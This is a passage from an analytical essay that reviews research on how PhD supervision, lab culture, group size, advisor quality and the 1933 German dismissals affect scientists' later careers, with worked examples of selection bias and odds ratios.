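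A supervisor's low output could also be the cause of student exploration rather than the result. A supervisor who has nearly stopped publishing may have no project to offer, so students have to find their own topics whether or not the supervisor wants them to explore. Exploration and low output would then be correlated even if exploration did not reduce the supervisor's output.

Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama also found that autonomy and exploration go with different kinds of later success, although they measured exploration against the conventions of science and not against the supervisor's papers. By their estimates, scientists who had worked on unconventional topics during the PhD were 67% more likely to have published an original paper in the previous five years, but they held no higher rank. Scientists who had had major responsibility for choosing subjects, forming hypotheses and writing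 were 37% more likely to reach associate professor than those who had had none, but their work was no more original. A funder hoping for new research directions may therefore not get them simply by giving students more freedom. (The next section returns to protégés who leave their mentor's topic.)

### Supervisors repeat their own training

PIs seem to act partly from habit, as well as by weighing pros and cons. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama compared how much responsibility supervisors had as PhD students with how much they gave their most recent student. Supervisors who had major responsibility for choosing their own PhD subject were 27% more likely to give their student major responsibility for that choice than supervisors who had none. The researchers found a similar link for forming hypotheses and a stronger one for running experiments, but none for planning experiments or writing.

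Supervisors also passed down unusual topics and methods. For instance, those who had used unorthodox methods as students were more likely to run labs that used them. These patterns held when Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama excluded people who had stayed in the same lab since the PhD. Field explained at most 6% of the variation in autonomy, so two supervisors in the same field can train students very differently.

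If supervisors do pass on the autonomy they had as students, the benefits of giving a student autonomy extend to her own students, but they would fade fast. Suppose the 27% is a difference in percentage points, as marginal effects usually are, and training caused all of it. Then if 100 students who had this responsibility went on to supervise, 27 more of them would pass it on than if they had not had it. One generation later, the difference would be about seven.

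The data are also weakened by having the same person describe both the training they received and the training they gave. A supervisor who believes in independence may remember having had more of it than they did. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama add that Japan's fairly closed career system might make the link between training received and training given stronger there than elsewhere.

### Whether stronger students explain the results

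Nobody in these studies assigned autonomy at random, and supervisors may give more of it to students who would have done well anyway, so selection could explain some or all of the link between autonomy and later success. The lab heads' accounts suggest that supervisors do favour able students in this way. One told Shibayama and colleagues that students at top universities could advance their research alone, while students at lower-ranked ones would be at a loss if a PI gave them autonomy. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama adjusted for publications before the PhD, and the link between autonomy and rank remained. But a publication record after two years of a master's programme is a limited measure of a person's promise as a scientist.

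Ability doesn't easily explain the 2019 result, however. If supervisors had given stronger students more autonomy, the students with more autonomy should have done better in the short term too, but they did worse. Favouring strong students would make the short-term harm of autonomy look smaller than it is and the long-term benefit look larger. Temperament is harder to rule out, because a stubborn or ambitious student might insist on choosing a hard question, publish late and eventually do well under any supervisor.

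The study of later careers also leaves out people who left academia. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama started with 1,546 Japanese PhD graduates, found that 587 (38%) were in academic jobs in 2017, and surveyed that group. Their analysis covers only those who had become supervisors. If autonomy helped some students succeed but led others to give up on research, the study would mostly record the successes.

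Randomly assigning autonomy to students in the same lab would answer much of this question, but few supervisors would agree to it. Comparing students with and without fellowships is more practical, since a fellowship can free a student from a supervisor's project. A later section examines fellowships.

### The case for routine projects

Many PIs would argue that a routine project is good training for a beginner. She learns the lab's methods on a problem where she can tell whether she has used them correctly, and she will probably have results to show for her first years. When an exploratory project fails, a beginner often can't tell whether the idea was wrong or she made a mistake.

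*Impact of PhD Supervising Setting* reports that PhD students whose official supervisor instructed them frequently were more likely to earn the degree and to work in a job related to their dissertation. It analysed a national survey, also used by Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017) in *Impact of Ph.D. training*, of about 5,000 people who had finished Japanese PhD programmes in 2012, 22% of whom had left without the degree. Supervisors may spend more time on promising students, but the result is still a reason for caution about treating autonomy as leaving students alone.

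Autonomy and close supervision can go together, though. In their survey of biology labs, Shibayama and colleagues found that lab heads who involved junior members in planning were also more likely to monitor students frequently and give them scientifically important projects. But in applied labs, those who favoured safe projects so that students could finish on time were less likely to involve students in planning. Some of their students were given an easy subject and got no practice in choosing one, which routine experiments can't make up for.

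The objection is strongest at the start of a PhD. Suppose that in a student's first year a routine project would yield 0.6 units of research now and 0.4 later, because all the methods are new to her, while a question of her own would yield 0.1 now and 0.3 later, because she lacks the skill to pursue it. The routine project is then better for the PI, the student and the funder. By her third year she can do routine work quickly, so another such project would teach her almost nothing but yield 1.0 now, which gives the PI more reason to keep her on routine work than in her first year. The choice is then like the one in the original example.

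## How research skills form inside a lab

Whatever her project, a doctoral student learns much of her trade from the people around her, most of whom are not the PI. Researchers have tried to work out how her learning is affected by who joins the lab's discussions, how often someone instructs her, how many other students want the PI's time, and how close she stays to the PI's topic. Because skill is hard to measure, most of them have measured careers instead, which depend partly on skill but also on reputation, contacts, job openings and whether the person wants to stay in academia. Only one of the main studies in this section scored skill itself.

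### Scoring skill from students' writing

Feldon, Litson and colleagues, in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, followed 336 students who started biology PhDs at 53 US universities in the fall of 2014. Each year for four years, they asked every student for a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal. Two raters, working blind, scored it from 0 to 3.25 on each of 12 skills. These included framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls, analysing data and thinking of other explanations for a result. The raters agreed closely with each other. (The students wrote these samples before language models could draft one for them. A later section takes up learning with AI help.)

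Many students did not improve. Over the four years, 25% stayed low and 26% declined, while about 35% got steadily better and 13% got worse and then better. Some of the decline may come from differences in the samples students submitted, since a student who hands in a polished exam proposal one year and a rough draft the next will seem to have lost skill.

In the second year, once the students had settled in a lab, the researchers asked them who in the lab took part in each of ten activities, from discussing ideas in the field to designing experiments. They checked which answers predicted growth. They also sorted the students into low, medium and high groups each year, and counted moving up or staying in the high group as progress.

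| What the student reported | What it predicted | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs joined lab discussions | Steady growth over four years | 4.20 (1.59 to 11.10) |
| Postdocs joined lab discussions | Progress from year 3 to year 4 | 5.14 (1.69 to 15.60) |
| Senior students joined lab discussions | Progress from year 3 to year 4 | 4.50 (1.39 to 14.58) |
| Senior students worked with the research literature | Progress from year 2 to year 3 | 3.85 (1.07 to 13.89) |

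Feldon and colleagues describe these odds ratios as how many times "as likely" students were to improve, which overstates the effect. Suppose 20% of students improve steadily in labs where postdocs stay out of the discussions. Their odds of improving are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplying by 4.20 gives odds of 1.05. That is a probability of 51%, about two and a half times the original 20%. Across the confidence interval, the probability would range from 28% to 74%.

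Having postdocs in the lab predicted skill growth only if they took part in the discussions. Nothing the PIs did predicted it. The researchers also interviewed 82 of the students, who described postdocs as valued mentors or instructors in about half of the interviews. The students most often mentioned hands-on teaching at the bench and feedback on their work.

### What the null result for PIs means

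It would be easy to conclude that PIs hardly matter, but the design gives them little chance to show an effect. Students ticked whether the PI took part in an activity, without saying how often or how well. If nearly every PI joins lab discussions, there are almost no students without such a PI to compare with. The questions about mentoring asked about the programme's faculty in general, so they would miss the difference between a good advisor and a bad one in the same department. PIs also hire the postdocs and decide whether the lab has a weekly meeting at which anyone can argue. (The next section turns to studies that try to isolate the advisor's own effect.)

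The positive results are also uncertain. The analysis covers 297 of the 336 students, and 57% of the skill scores were missing by the fourth year. Only 7% of students, or about 20 people, made progress between the third and fourth years, and the researchers tested 78 possible predictors. They corrected for the number of tests, but with so few cases the size of any effect can barely be estimated. Stronger students may also have chosen labs with lively discussions, or labs with enough time for discussion may be better in other ways.

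Still, the finding is plausible. In a discussion, a beginner hears someone a few years ahead of her explain why an experiment won't work, and she can ask questions she might not ask the PI. The result for senior students matters more to machine learning groups than the result for postdocs, but the evidence for it is weaker, because senior students' participation in discussions predicted progress between two particular years but not steady growth over all four.

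### Who gives the instruction

The Japanese national survey of doctoral graduates seems to point the other way. Shibayama and Kobayashi used it to compare instruction from official supervisors, other faculty and non-faculty researchers, typically postdocs or senior students. Instruction from non-faculty researchers had no clear link with finishing on time, publishing more or earning more. In science, engineering and agriculture, graduates who had received more of it were less likely to hold academic jobs. It was positively associated only with graduates' satisfaction with the PhD.

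The two studies measured different things, however. The Japanese graduates named the two people who had instructed them most often, so a postdoc on the list often took the place of a professor. A postdoc who speaks up in a lab meeting adds to what the PI does. A lab could therefore gain from having postdocs present but lose from leaving supervision to them. Shibayama and Kobayashi also measured outcomes only a year and a half after graduation, and they did not measure skill. A graduate's paper count at that point depends heavily on which projects she happened to join.

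Instruction from professors was linked to more benefits. About half of the graduates had received it at least weekly from their official supervisor, while 11% had no faculty member who instructed them even monthly. Each step up in how often the supervisor instructed them, on a five-step scale from never to weekly, was associated with about 15% higher odds of finishing the degree on time. At higher-ranked universities, each step up in instruction from professors at other universities was associated with about 6% more papers. Graduates of higher-ranked universities who left academia also earned about 280 yen more an hour if two faculty members had instructed them frequently instead of one. The average hourly wage across the survey was about 2,200 yen.

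Some of these links may reflect which students got the most attention. At lower-ranked universities, students who received frequent instruction from their supervisors published slightly less, and Shibayama and Kobayashi suspect that weak students needed more help. They controlled for a few signs of ability and motivation, such as whether the student had won a national fellowship, but these controls can't remove the problem.

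Students may also benefit from having more than one supervisor. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those who had several PhD supervisors went on to supervise more PhD students themselves. Those whose supervisors came from different areas were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

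### Big groups and the students who leave

Shibayama and Kobayashi suggest that frequent teaching by postdocs and older students might be a sign of a large lab with fierce competition, which could explain why fewer of its graduates hold academic jobs. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied group size directly in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. They combined a volunteer-built record of who trained whom with a publication database, covering 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. A mentee's group was everyone who finished training with the same mentor within five years of her. They classed groups in the top quarter by size for their year as big and those in the bottom quarter as small.

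Physics World's *early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave* counts a mentee as having "survived" if they trained at least one person within 25 years. In physics in 1990, 61% of mentees from small groups survived, compared with 33% from big groups. But among those who survived, mentees from big groups had more citations per year and trained more mentees.

Comparing only the students who stay can make a big group look like a better place to learn even if it teaches no better. Suppose that a big and a small group each take in 100 students of the same ability and teach them equally well. In each group, 30 students would write 60 papers over a full career, 30 would write 30 and 40 would write 10. The small group loses its weakest 40 students, and the big group loses its weakest 40 and its middle 30.

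| | Small group | Big group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who start | 100 | 100 |
| Students who stay in research | 60 | 30 |
| Papers per student who stays | 45 | 60 |
| Papers per student who starts, if leavers write none | 27 | 18 |

The people who stayed in the big group write a third more papers each, but nobody learned more there, and the group lost 30 people who would have done useful work. A student choosing a lab should look at the bottom row, because she doesn't yet know whether she will stay.

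Dropout can't explain everything that Xing and colleagues found. Losing weaker students raises the average of those who remain, but it doesn't create more highly successful people, and the example has 30 of them in each group. In chemistry and physics, mentees from big groups who graduated in the early 1990s were more likely than those from small groups to train more than about five students themselves, even counting everyone who had left. In neuroscience, mentees from small groups were slightly ahead however many students were used as the threshold. Big groups in chemistry and physics may have taught some of their members more, or taken in stronger people. They may also have passed on a habit of running big labs, which isn't the same as research skill.

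Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains the dropout. Mentees of more productive mentors were less likely to survive. In big groups, survivors had written more papers with the mentor during training than dropouts had, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. This could be because a busy PI can look after only some students, or because the PI picks the most promising ones to write with.

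The researchers matched mentees on factors including their mentors' output and their own early publications, and the gap in survival remained. They had no measure of the mentees' ability before training. Early publications are also partly a result of training, so matching on them could hide some of a good group's effect.

The records may also be biased because volunteers compile them and are presumably more likely to enter people who stayed in science. If a mentor trained ten people and four went on to train others, a complete record would show a large group with 40% survival. If volunteers entered only those four, the record would show a small group with 100% survival. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing, and they chose the three best-covered fields to limit the problem.

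The study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as "Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups", so "thrive" now describes big groups instead of small ones. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), the later analysis used data from more than 1.5 million researchers and reached the same main conclusions. Which kind of group is better depends on what counts as success. By the preprint's main definition, a graduate who spends her career doing research at an AI company and never supervises a student has dropped out, but a funder who cares about *L* should count her work in full.

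Students in a large group can still get attention from mentors. NERDS, a Copenhagen research group that includes one of the paper's authors, describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors who are not too busy.

### Staying close to the advisor's topic

Evidence is divided on whether students benefit from moving to topics distant from their advisor's. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, found that protégés had their greatest impact when they broke from their mentor's topics and wrote no more than a small portion of their papers with the mentor.

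Their data covered 37,157 scientists and more than a million papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), published by Uzzi's business school. Famous mentors attract strong students, so the researchers compared mentors in the same field, at equally prestigious universities, with similar numbers of students, papers and citations. Some of these mentors later won a major scientific prize. The analysis used only the years before the prize, when the prize could not yet have attracted better students.

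Students of the future winners were several times as likely as students of the matched mentors to reach the top of their field. In the first ten years of their careers, though, they published less and had fewer citations, and they pulled ahead only in the second decade. Uzzi attributes the slow start to their more controversial work, which takes longer to win recognition. The students who did best had trained with a future winner and then moved to other topics.

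Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi infer that the winners passed on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of choosing a question or working with collaborators, which people mostly learn by doing. But future prizewinners may already have stood out to colleagues and applicants in ways that no database records. If so, the matched mentors did not attract comparable students. Roberta Sinatra, who co-wrote the group-size study, noted in Chemistry World that the analysis also leaves out students who never published or who left early. If moving to a new topic leads some people to fail and quit, looking only at those who remain will make the move seem safer than it is.

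Ding, Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about topics in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*. They studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained in the labs of 5,632 PIs between 1985 and 2009 and later became PIs themselves. In their first ten years as PIs, those whose research overlapped more with their advisor's published more, had more top-cited papers, and were more likely to win an R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent project. Overlap was unrelated to how disruptive their papers were, meaning how often later work cites a paper without also citing the work it built on.

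Timing can partly reconcile the two studies. Ding and colleagues follow scientists only through their first ten years as PIs, and a grant committee can more easily trust a young scientist who proposes work she has already shown she can do. Leaving the advisor's topic might hurt her career early on and help it later. The late rise of the future winners' students fits this only loosely, because it describes all of those students, including the ones who kept their advisor's topic.

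The benefit of overlap may also depend on the advisor's status. In an earlier draft with a somewhat larger sample, Ding and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the advisor's status rose, including when the advisor won a major award. Consistent with this, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi found that among students of future prizewinners, those who worked away from the mentor's topic were the most successful.

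The findings on impact still conflict. The draft reported only weak evidence that topic overlap went with greater scientific impact, but the later version links overlap to citations and top-cited papers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that protégés do their best work elsewhere. Ding and colleagues' sample also includes only people who became PIs. If leaving the topic makes it harder to become a PI, those who left and still became PIs are an unusually strong group, yet the students who stayed close to the topic did better than they did.

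Both teams attribute their results to tacit knowledge, but they draw opposite conclusions from it about students' choice of topic. Neither team observed students learning. They inferred skill from grants, papers, citations and prizes, any of which could also reflect an advisor's contacts or a fashionable field. Feldon and colleagues scored skill directly, but they did not compare students' topics with their PIs'. So there is no direct evidence on whether students learn more by staying close to their advisor's work, only on how their careers tend to go afterwards.

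Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had done both a PhD and a postdoc. Those who combined ideas from their two mentors were more successful in academia, and the postdoc mentor mattered more than the PhD mentor. Most machine learning students never do a postdoc, so they would have to find a second mentor another way, perhaps through a co-advisor or a summer in another group. A student whose PI taught her to catch test questions that have leaked into training data could do the same in a group that works on a different problem and hasn't thought to check for them.

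## Whether better advisors make better researchers

Students and advisors mostly choose each other, so the careers of a good advisor's students depend both on how able the students already were and on what they learned. Comparing famous mentors with similar but less famous ones, as the study of future prizewinners did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Random assignment would, but universities don't assign advisors at random. Economists have therefore looked for events that changed who taught whom for reasons unrelated to these choices, or for comparisons that aren't affected by how students sorted themselves among advisors.

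### The dismissals of 1933

On April 7, 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin, the other leading department, lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used this unevenness to study the 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Because they trained so long ago, he could follow their whole careers.

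Waldinger scored each professor by the articles they published in top journals between 1925 and 1932, weighted by how often later work cited them. A department's quality was the average of its professors' scores, so a dismissal could raise or lower it, depending on whether the professor was below or above that average. The dismissed professors made up 18% of the staff and had produced 47% of the citation-weighted output, but quality rose in several departments because the people they lost were below average.

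Simply comparing students from strong and weak departments would not show what the professors contributed. Graduates of the ten best departments were about twice as likely to become full professors as graduates of the others (25% against 12%), but outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for the PhD. Waldinger instead used the dismissals as an instrumental variable, the same method that Stuen and his colleagues used for enrolment. It works in three steps:

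1. For each department, work out how much the dismissals alone changed average quality. Where nobody was dismissed, the change is zero.
2. Use that figure to predict the quality of the professors whom students had after 1933.
3. Check whether students' outcomes changed more where predicted quality changed more, after allowing for lasting differences between departments and for anything that affected every student who graduated in the same year.

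The method compares each department with its own past, so Göttingen's initially better students don't distort the result. Waldinger treated the number of students per professor in the same way, to avoid mistaking the effect of crowding for that of weaker professors.

Waldinger reports the effects of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how far departments typically were from the average:

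| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is a little over half of the average, which is very large for students who had already got into a doctoral programme.

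The method assumes that departments with and without dismissals would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Waldinger reports several checks that support this. It also assumes that the dismissals affected students only through the quality and number of their professors, which is harder to believe. A student whose supervisor was dismissed halfway through a thesis had to continue with someone who might not know the topic, and lost the person most likely to recommend her for a job. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, so they could hardly keep advising their students informally. Jewish students suffered persecution themselves, but they were few, and the results did not change when Waldinger left them out.

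Students who finished in 1937 or 1938 had mostly begun their theses after the dismissals, so fewer lost a supervisor midway, but they had more time to go elsewhere. The average student changed university about once, and if the best students stopped going to Göttingen after 1933, selection explains some of the decline there.

### Professors in the same departments

In *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study, Waldinger (2008) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany. Their output did not depend on how many colleagues they had lost or how good those colleagues had been. This was true even within a speciality, such as among the theoretical physicists of one department. The published version reaches the same conclusion about local colleagues, including the very best ones. These results suggest that the dismissals did not hurt students mainly by disrupting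 whole departments, since that should have hurt the remaining professors too.

Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* links the two findings by suggesting that the local department matters more to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. But young researchers also have more left to learn, and the results can't show which explanation matters more. A student at a weakened department might have learned less mathematics, or she might have learned as much but known fewer people who could help her find a post. The effect on lifetime citations makes it less likely that jobs explain everything, though a mathematician with a university post has far more time to write papers that others can cite.

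Professors did produce less after losing a co-author. In the 2008 draft, losing one of average quality reduced output by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and only recent collaborations mattered. Mathematicians rarely wrote together, so Waldinger could not study this effect among them. A student's relationship with her supervisor is surely more like co-authorship than like being in the same department. So part of the harm to students may have come from losing a close collaborator, which hurts established scientists too, rather than from worse training.

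### Eight economics schools

Angrist and Diederichs (2024), in *Dissertation Paths*, linked about 8,000 economics PhD graduates of Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Princeton, Stanford and Yale to their advisors and publications. For their main estimates, which cover 5,676 people who graduated between 1994 and 2017, they counted the papers each person published in 137 widely cited journals in the six years after graduating. The average was 1.56 papers, but about half of the economics department graduates published none in these journals.

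For each student, Angrist and Diederichs averaged the number of papers her advisors had published in the previous five years. Each additional paper in that average was associated with 0.12 more papers by the student, or about 7%. Each additional paper in the average output of the advisors' recent students was associated with 0.43 more, or about 25%. The number of students an advisor had recently supervised was more weakly associated with the new student's output, and this association mostly disappeared once they accounted for the other two measures.

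Students who had written a paper with an advisor by the year they graduated did no better afterwards than other students who had published by then. Students whose thesis cited an advisor's work published about 15% more. This fits the finding in biomedicine that people whose research overlaps with their advisor's do better early on, though a citation is a rough measure of a shared topic.

Ambitious students seek out the advisors whose former students have published the most, and those advisors can pick the best applicants. The 25% could then appear even if the advisors taught their students nothing, so an applicant can't conclude from it that she should look for such an advisor.

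To deal with this, Angrist and Diederichs grouped graduates by school and three-year period instead of comparing students within a school. They asked whether a school's graduates from periods when its advisors were stronger published more on average. They allowed for lasting differences between schools and for changes that affected all eight schools.

Suppose that a school has ten strong students, who would publish four papers each under any advisor, and ten weaker ones, who would publish one each. The strong students all choose a star advisor who adds nothing, and the weaker ones go to an ordinary advisor. Comparing the two advisors' students makes the star appear to add three papers per student. But when another ordinary advisor replaces the star, the strong students still publish four papers each and the school's average stays at 2.5. If the star had added one paper per advisee, the average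 would have been 3.0 and would have fallen to 2.5 when the star left. Neither average depends on which ten students chose the star.

Most of the links were weak at the school level. The success of an advisor's past students had been the best of the three continuous measures in the student-level comparison, but at the school level its effect was smaller and very uncertain. The number of students an advisor had supervised had no effect. Angrist and Diederichs suggest that successful advisors attract students who are already likely to succeed, and may not improve their chances.

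Advisors' own research was an exception. One more paper per advisor raised graduates' output by 0.16 papers, slightly more than in the student-level comparison, and this effect is unlikely to be due to chance. If it held over a wide range, advisors who averaged five more papers over five years would add 0.8 papers per graduate, about half the average. The study therefore does not show that advisors make no difference.

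### What the school average can hide

Grouping students by school doesn't remove sorting between schools. If a department hires several productive economists and better applicants then choose it over its rivals, its students will do better on average even if the new professors have no effect on them. A large donation might also pay for better professors and for more generous stipends that attract better applicants. Controlling for lasting differences between schools doesn't solve either problem, because these changes happen over time. The 0.16 estimate could therefore still be too high.

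Angrist and Diederichs also studied leading advisors who changed schools. When advisors who had supervised many students moved, students at the new school soon began to work with them and cite them. But when the advisors with the most successful past students moved, there was little sign that the new school's graduates published more. This is somewhat surprising, since such advisors ought to attract better applicants as well as teach.

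However, a real benefit would be hard to see in these averages. If an advisor takes on three of the 25 students in each cohort and each of the three publishes one more paper as a result, the school's average rises by only 0.12 papers per student. Ordinary differences between cohorts could easily hide that. A new advisor also has little time to influence students who are about to graduate, so the first few cohorts are weak evidence about her teaching.

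Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017) found much larger differences between advisors in a leading physics programme. They used professor turnover to deal with sorting, and estimated that raising an advisor's quality by one standard deviation led to 0.64 more first-authored papers in top journals by the end of the doctorate. But they defined quality as the ability to improve a student's research record, while Angrist and Diederichs used characteristics that an applicant could find on an advisor's CV. Both findings can be true if advisors differ a great deal in ways their CVs barely show. The physics result also concerns papers written during the PhD, so some advisors may have had better projects to give out.

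### Larger cohorts and crowded supervisors

Students in larger cohorts at the eight economics schools did not do worse, which suggests that advisors' attention was not scarce. Each additional graduate added about 1.4 to 1.6 papers over the next six years, close to what the average graduate published, and the gain did not clearly shrink as cohorts grew. Angrist and Diederichs conclude that a department can increase its graduates' total output cheaply by admitting more students. The busiest tenth of advisors accounted for about half of all advising relationships, so many of the others presumably had time to spare.

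This result concerns research after graduation, so it is closer to *L*, the later research made possible by training, than the earlier finding that enrolment raises a department's current output. Schools may have admitted more people in years with strong applicants, which would hide any harm from crowding. The gain to a school can also exceed the gain to economics. If MIT admits ten more students who would otherwise have gone to Rochester and published just as much there, MIT's total rises but the field's doesn't. This is a serious possibility, since Angrist and Diederichs cite earlier data suggesting that graduates of Rochester and a few other good departments publish about as well as those of Harvard and MIT.

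Crowding looks more harmful when students share a supervisor. In *What makes a productive Ph.D. student?*, Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin (2022) analysed all 77,143 people who earned science and engineering PhDs in France between 2000 and 2014. Students published less during the PhD if their supervisor had more students. They published more if their supervisor was productive, in mid-career, a woman, or the holder of a national grant, and less if the supervisor had a lot of mentoring experience, which Corsini and colleagues had expected to help.

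These are associations, and they describe output during the PhD, or *N*, more than training. A professor who has supervised few students may work closely with her current ones because she needs papers for her next promotion. They would then publish more as students whether or not they learned more. The French result is compatible with the economics one, because a department can add ten students without giving them all to one professor. But it is a reason not to apply the economics result to a single lab that doubles in size.

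### Physicians who trained at the NIH

During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could meet their military obligation by doing research for two or three years at the NIH through its Associate Training Programs. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) traces the careers of 3,075 men who interviewed for the programs between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not.

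The draft makes this group unusually useful because many of these doctors applied mainly to stay out of the war, whereas applicants for research training normally already want to be researchers. Anthony Fauci, who later led the NIH's infectious disease institute, recalled that he went because he "didn't have any choice". Everyone in the comparison had also passed a first screening of transcripts and references.

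The interviewers still did not choose at random. Doctors who had published, had a PhD or had gone to a research-heavy medical school were more likely to get in. Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each person by the inverse of his chance of ending up in his group. Suppose that 100 applicants had published and 80 of them attended, while another 100 had not published and 50 attended. Each published attendee counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people, and each published non-attendee as 1/0.2, or 5 people. Everyone who had not published counts as 1/0.5, or 2 people. The attendees and the non-attendees then each represent 100 published and 100 unpublished doctors, so earlier publications can't explain a difference in their careers.

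Before weighting, 69% of attendees and 46% of non-attendees took a research-focused job after training. After weighting, attending raised the chance of taking one by 17 percentage points. Azoulay and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", but that is again an odds ratio (2.17). A 17-point rise from 46% makes a research job about 1.4 times as likely. That is still a large effect for two or three years of training, and a similar gap remained at the end of their careers.

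Attendees also published about 64% more papers over the rest of their careers. This estimate is further adjusted for doctors who left research, and is meant to show what would have happened if everyone had stayed. The adjustment uses only what was known about applicants beforehand, so it can't fully correct for differences between the attendees and non-attendees who stayed in research.

The training also influenced what kind of research people did. Attendees' output rose most in laboratory science and in work linking laboratory findings to disease, an NIH speciality. It rose only modestly in ordinary clinical research, and that increase could be due to chance. Selection on general ability seems unlikely to explain this pattern, though interviewers may have preferred applicants who already liked laboratory work.

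Weighting can balance only the traits that Azoulay and colleagues could measure. Attendees had applied to more NIH institutes than non-attendees (3.9 against 2.9), which may reflect greater enthusiasm for research. The surviving records don't show who received an offer, so some non-attendees may have turned one down. On the other hand, the interviewers had little information to judge by and admitted that picking future scientists was very difficult. Harold Varmus, who attended and later won a Nobel Prize, thought his background in literature had helped him more than his interest in his interviewer's field, because the interviewer liked to read.

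Many of the non-attendees received research training in university hospitals, and attending added only about six months to total training. The comparison is therefore mostly between the NIH and other places to train. It doesn't isolate the advisor's effect, because associates also had evening courses, well-equipped laboratories and hundreds of ambitious colleagues. Christian Anfinsen, an NIH scientist and Nobel laureate, thought it important that associates worked on problems of their own choice and were not "servants" on their supervisor's project. PIs have reason to withhold that kind of autonomy when they need results for the next grant.

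### Why the results differ

Losing much of a department can hurt students even when losing or hiring one star makes little difference. Suppose a department has 30 students and six excellent supervisors, each of whom could take ten. It can lose three of the six before any student has to settle for someone worse, and hiring a seventh changes nothing. But if it loses a fourth, ten students have to find a weaker supervisor. German mathematics departments had about seven professors on average, and often took years to fill a vacancy because the state did not want to pay a new salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension. Elite economics departments probably have enough good advisors that one arrival or departure matters little to the average student.

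The outcomes differ as well. The NIH study's clearest result is that training led more doctors into research, when most could have had a comfortable career seeing patients. Much of the mathematics study is also about whether students became researchers at all, rather than how good they became. About half of the students had also qualified as high school teachers, and 70% have no lifetime citations, so the 16-point effect on having any citations is an effect on joining the 30% with citations. Whether students enter research matters a great deal for *L*, which counts only research.

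This can't fully explain why the economics results are weaker. Half of those graduates published nothing in the listed journals either, so a good advisor had plenty of room to turn non-publishers into publishers. The more likely reason is that all eight schools are excellent. A student who doesn't get the most famous advisor at Princeton gets another successful economist, while a German student in 1935 might have had a professor who had published nothing of note in years. Studying only elite schools leaves out most of the range of advisor quality.

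It is unclear how far the German results apply today. Waldinger argues that they do, because mathematicians in the 1930s published in journals, went to conferences and wrote recommendation letters much like today's. But he expected local colleagues to matter less now that travel and communication are cheap, and some of that must apply to students. A machine learning student can join an online reading group or find a co-author on another continent. It is harder to get a stranger to read a confused first draft every week, so she probably still needs someone nearby for that.

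Departments also vary in how many people could replace an advisor. In a large machine learning department, a student whose advisor leaves for a company can often find someone else who knows the area. In a new subfield where only one professor at the university can judge the work, a student who lost that professor would be in much the same position as a student at Göttingen in 1934.

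## Why training takes longer before independent work begins

In 1980, biomedical scientists were on average 35.7 years old when they won their first R01 grant from the NIH. By 2016 the average had risen to 43, according to the blog Nintil. Clancy, who writes a newsletter reviewing research on innovation, reports that the age at first NIH grant kept rising through 2020.

Scientists may start independent work later because they have more to learn, or because they have learned enough but must wait for a job. If they need the time to learn, shortening their training would produce people who can't yet do the work. Shortening it would do much less harm if they are only waiting.

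### The burden of knowledge

The first explanation, developed by the economist Benjamin Jones, is that each generation of scientists has to learn part of what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and those discoveries keep accumulating. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that newcomers can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower part of their field. Those who choose a narrower part will need collaborators who know the rest.

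In its simplest form, the relationship is

*E* = *b* × *D*

where *E* is the time a newcomer spends in training, *D* is the time it would take to learn everything that research in the field draws on, and *b* is the share of it that she learns. If a project needs all of that knowledge, it needs a team of 1/*b* people, rounded up.

Suppose a field takes eight years to learn completely and students train for four. Each student learns half of it, so a project takes two people. A generation later, the field takes 15 years to learn and students train for five. Each now learns a third, so a project takes three people. The amount to learn has nearly doubled, but training has lengthened by only a year because students have also narrowed what they study. The length of a PhD alone is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

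### When another year of study pays

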